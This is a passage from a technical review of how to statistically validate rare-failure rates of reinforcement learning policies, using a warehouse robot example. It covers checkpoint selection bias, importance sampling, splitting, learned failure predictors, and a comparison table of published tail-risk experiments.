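The mathematics still holds if the policy changes during the test, but the conclusion is weaker. When M reaches 20, the operator has evidence that the rate was below 0.0001 for at least some of the episodes. Those episodes may all have come from earlier policies, so the result is not evidence that the current policy meets the requirement.

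### Testing many checkpoints

Training programs save a copy of the policy at regular intervals, called a checkpoint. A team may test 20 checkpoints and deploy one that passes. If all 20 exceed the limit exactly once in 10,000 episodes and the tests are independent, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

Repeated testing is most misleading for policies that only just miss the requirement. With 20 such policies, the chance of at least one pass is 64%. If all 20 had twice the permitted rate, it would be about 5%.

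One remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. Each checkpoint then needs 59,912 clean episodes, or about 1.2 million for all 20. Separating selection from validation takes far fewer episodes. The team could run 500 episodes of each checkpoint, pick the best one by any method, and test only that one on 29,956 fresh episodes, for a total of about 40,000. The screening episodes cannot count towards the final test, because the team chose the policy for doing well on them.

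Retraining after a failed test creates the same problem, and nobody knows in advance how many attempts there will be. The team can allow an error of 2.5% on the first attempt and halve the allowance on each later one. The total error then stays below 5% however many attempts there are. The first three attempts need about 36,900, 43,800 and 50,700 clean episodes.

Comparisons between algorithms raise a similar issue. Hou and colleagues made 30 comparisons of BCPPO with other methods, and the 95% intervals favoured BCPPO on both return and tail cost in only three. They note that they did not correct these intervals for multiple comparisons.

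Reusing test conditions can also bias the results. Hou and colleagues tested every policy on one set of 20 random seeds, and Tetteh and Fleming used one set of 100. This makes comparisons fairer, because each policy faces the same starting conditions. But if those conditions happen to be easy, every policy looks safer than it is. If an engineer repeatedly adjusts an algorithm after seeing its results on the same seeds, those seeds no longer provide an independent test.

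### Causing rare failures in simulation

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of episodes needed by making failures more common and correcting for the change. In importance sampling, the tester alters the environment's randomness and weights each episode by its probability in the original environment divided by its probability in the altered one. This resembles reweighting old data, but here the policy stays fixed and the tester chooses the new distribution.

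Suppose a sensor fault occurs in one episode out of 5,000, and 30% of faults push the robot's cost above 150. The tester makes the fault occur in half of all simulated episodes and gives each of those a weight of (1/5,000)/(1/2) = 0.0004. In 1,000 episodes there are about 150 exceedances with the fault, so the estimated rate is

150 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.00006,

with a standard error of 0.0000045. Counting would need about 2.9 million ordinary episodes to be as accurate. But the calculation covers only exceedances caused by the fault. The blind corner is no more common in this simulation than before, and the test would probably miss it.

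Davar and colleagues point out that importance sampling in finance works well only if the tester knows which input changes lead to extreme losses, and this may be unclear in a complex portfolio.

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare, high cost in stages. The simulator saves its state whenever the running cost first reaches a chosen level, then starts many new runs from the saved states. Suppose two intermediate levels divide the climb to a cost of 150 into three stages, and about one run in 22 completes each stage. The probability of exceeding 150 is then about (1/22)³, or roughly 0.0001. With 2,000 runs per stage, the relative error is about 18% under ideal conditions. Running ordinary episodes and counting those that exceed 150 would take more than 300,000 episodes to match that.

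Ideally, the saved states are all equally likely to lead to disaster. If 90 of them come from ordinary crowding and only one or two from the blind corner, the result depends heavily on those one or two. The simulator must also add new randomness after each restart, or all the copies of a run will be identical.

A learned failure predictor can direct the search. If f(x) is the probability that starting situation x leads to a failure, the most accurate estimate comes from sampling situations in proportion to

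(natural probability of x) · √f(x).

A situation with 100 times the failure probability should therefore come up ten times as often, relative to its natural frequency. But a good policy provides few failures to learn f from. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained the predictor on failures of weaker versions of the agent, saved earlier in training. In simulated driving and humanoid control, they found failures and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

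This approach assumes that the final policy fails in the same situations as its predecessors, but the corner-cutting robot fails in different ones. Suppose the predictor rates the corner as safe and samples corner incidents at a tenth of their natural rate. They would then occur in one simulated episode out of 20,000, and a test of 10,000 episodes would have a 61% chance of including none. If the predictor gave them zero probability, the estimate would omit them no matter how many episodes were run.

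In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues reported the largest speed-up. They trained the simulated vehicles around an automated car to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and used importance weights to correct for this. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. A 1,000-fold speed-up would reduce the operator's 29,956 episodes to about 30, but nobody has shown that this is possible for the warehouse problem.

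Ahn and colleagues cite work on these methods from as recently as 2025, but note that the methods typically require known probability distributions, which are often unavailable in practice. A simulator uses assumed distributions instead. If real workers step into the aisle twice as often as simulated ones, a precise estimate of the simulated failure rate can still be wrong for the warehouse. The costs in a simulator may also be artificial. Hou and colleagues imposed a cost whenever the length of the robot's observation vector exceeded 15, which they describe as a stress test, not a model of a physical hazard.

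Real episodes avoid that problem but take much longer. At one step per second, 29,956 episodes would take one robot 347 days of continuous running. People would also be exposed to the harm that the test was meant to detect, since a robot exactly at the permitted rate would exceed 150 about three times.

### What the published experiments tested

The main experiments with tail-aware reinforcement learning differ greatly in size and in what they compared:

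| Method | Episodes behind each result | Training runs | Tail level | True tail known? | What the experiment tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO (Hou and colleagues) | 20 | 5 | 0.05 | No | Policies |
| Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic | 30 | 5 | None (mean cost) | No | Policies |
| OQ-SAC and others (Tetteh and Fleming) | 100 | Mostly 3 | 0.1 | No | Policies |
| EVO (Gao and colleagues) | Episodes from training | 6 | Changes during training | No | Policies, and fit to training costs |
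| EVAC | Repeated runs from one starting state | 5 | 0.05 in most tests | No | Policies, and the whole predicted distribution |
| POTPG, artificial costs (Davar and colleagues) | 2,000 | 50 | 0.002 | Yes, from a formula | Policies and CVaR estimates |
| POTPG, hedging | 1,000 or 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | Approximately, from a million paths | Policies and CVaR estimates |
| POTPG's neural-network successor (Pérez Mendoza and Godin) | 100,000 ordinary and 3,000 extreme paths | 4 in the training comparison | 0.001 | No | Policies |

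None of these experiments validated a tail bound. The two POTPG experiments came closest, but they measured root-mean-square error, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, whereas a safety bound fails only when it is too low.

In the hedging comparison, Davar and colleagues compared each estimate with the CVaR of the best policy, not with that of the policy that produced the data. The true CVaR ranged only from about 40 to 46 across all the policies they considered, so this mismatch explains little of the error of 17 with 1,000 paths, but it could explain a larger share of the error of 7 with 10,000 paths.

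The tests of conformal methods checked stated bounds, but the tests with a changing policy used risk levels of 0.1 or more, and the tests at p = 0.0001 had no learning agent.

The small tests in the table were still useful for finding failures. Hou and colleagues found that 18 of their 175 trained policies met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it in at least one of 20 episodes. Tetteh and Fleming's 100 episodes were enough to reveal tail costs several times the limit, but too few to decide a close case such as the Walker2d policy at 28.3, because that estimate averages only ten episodes. Even their 200 HalfCheetah episodes without a violation show only that the exceedance rate is at most 1.5%, at 95% confidence, which is 150 times the warehouse operator's limit.

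Thousands of test episodes can establish that one policy is safe, but not that the algorithm will produce a safe policy next time. Confidence in the algorithm is limited by the number of training runs. If three runs all give safe policies, up to 63% of future runs could still give unsafe ones, at 95% confidence. With six safe runs out of six, the figure is 39%. An operator who retrains a robot therefore has to test the new policy, even if the algorithm and its settings are unchanged.

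Pérez Mendoza and Godin came closest to having enough data for a direct test. They collected their 3,000 extreme price paths by keeping about one in a thousand of the paths they simulated, which implies that they simulated roughly three million. Running both policies on all of them would have given about 3,000 losses in the worst 0.1% for each policy. That would have been enough to estimate accurately the CVaR(0.001) that the policies were trained to minimise, and to test the GPD estimate against it.
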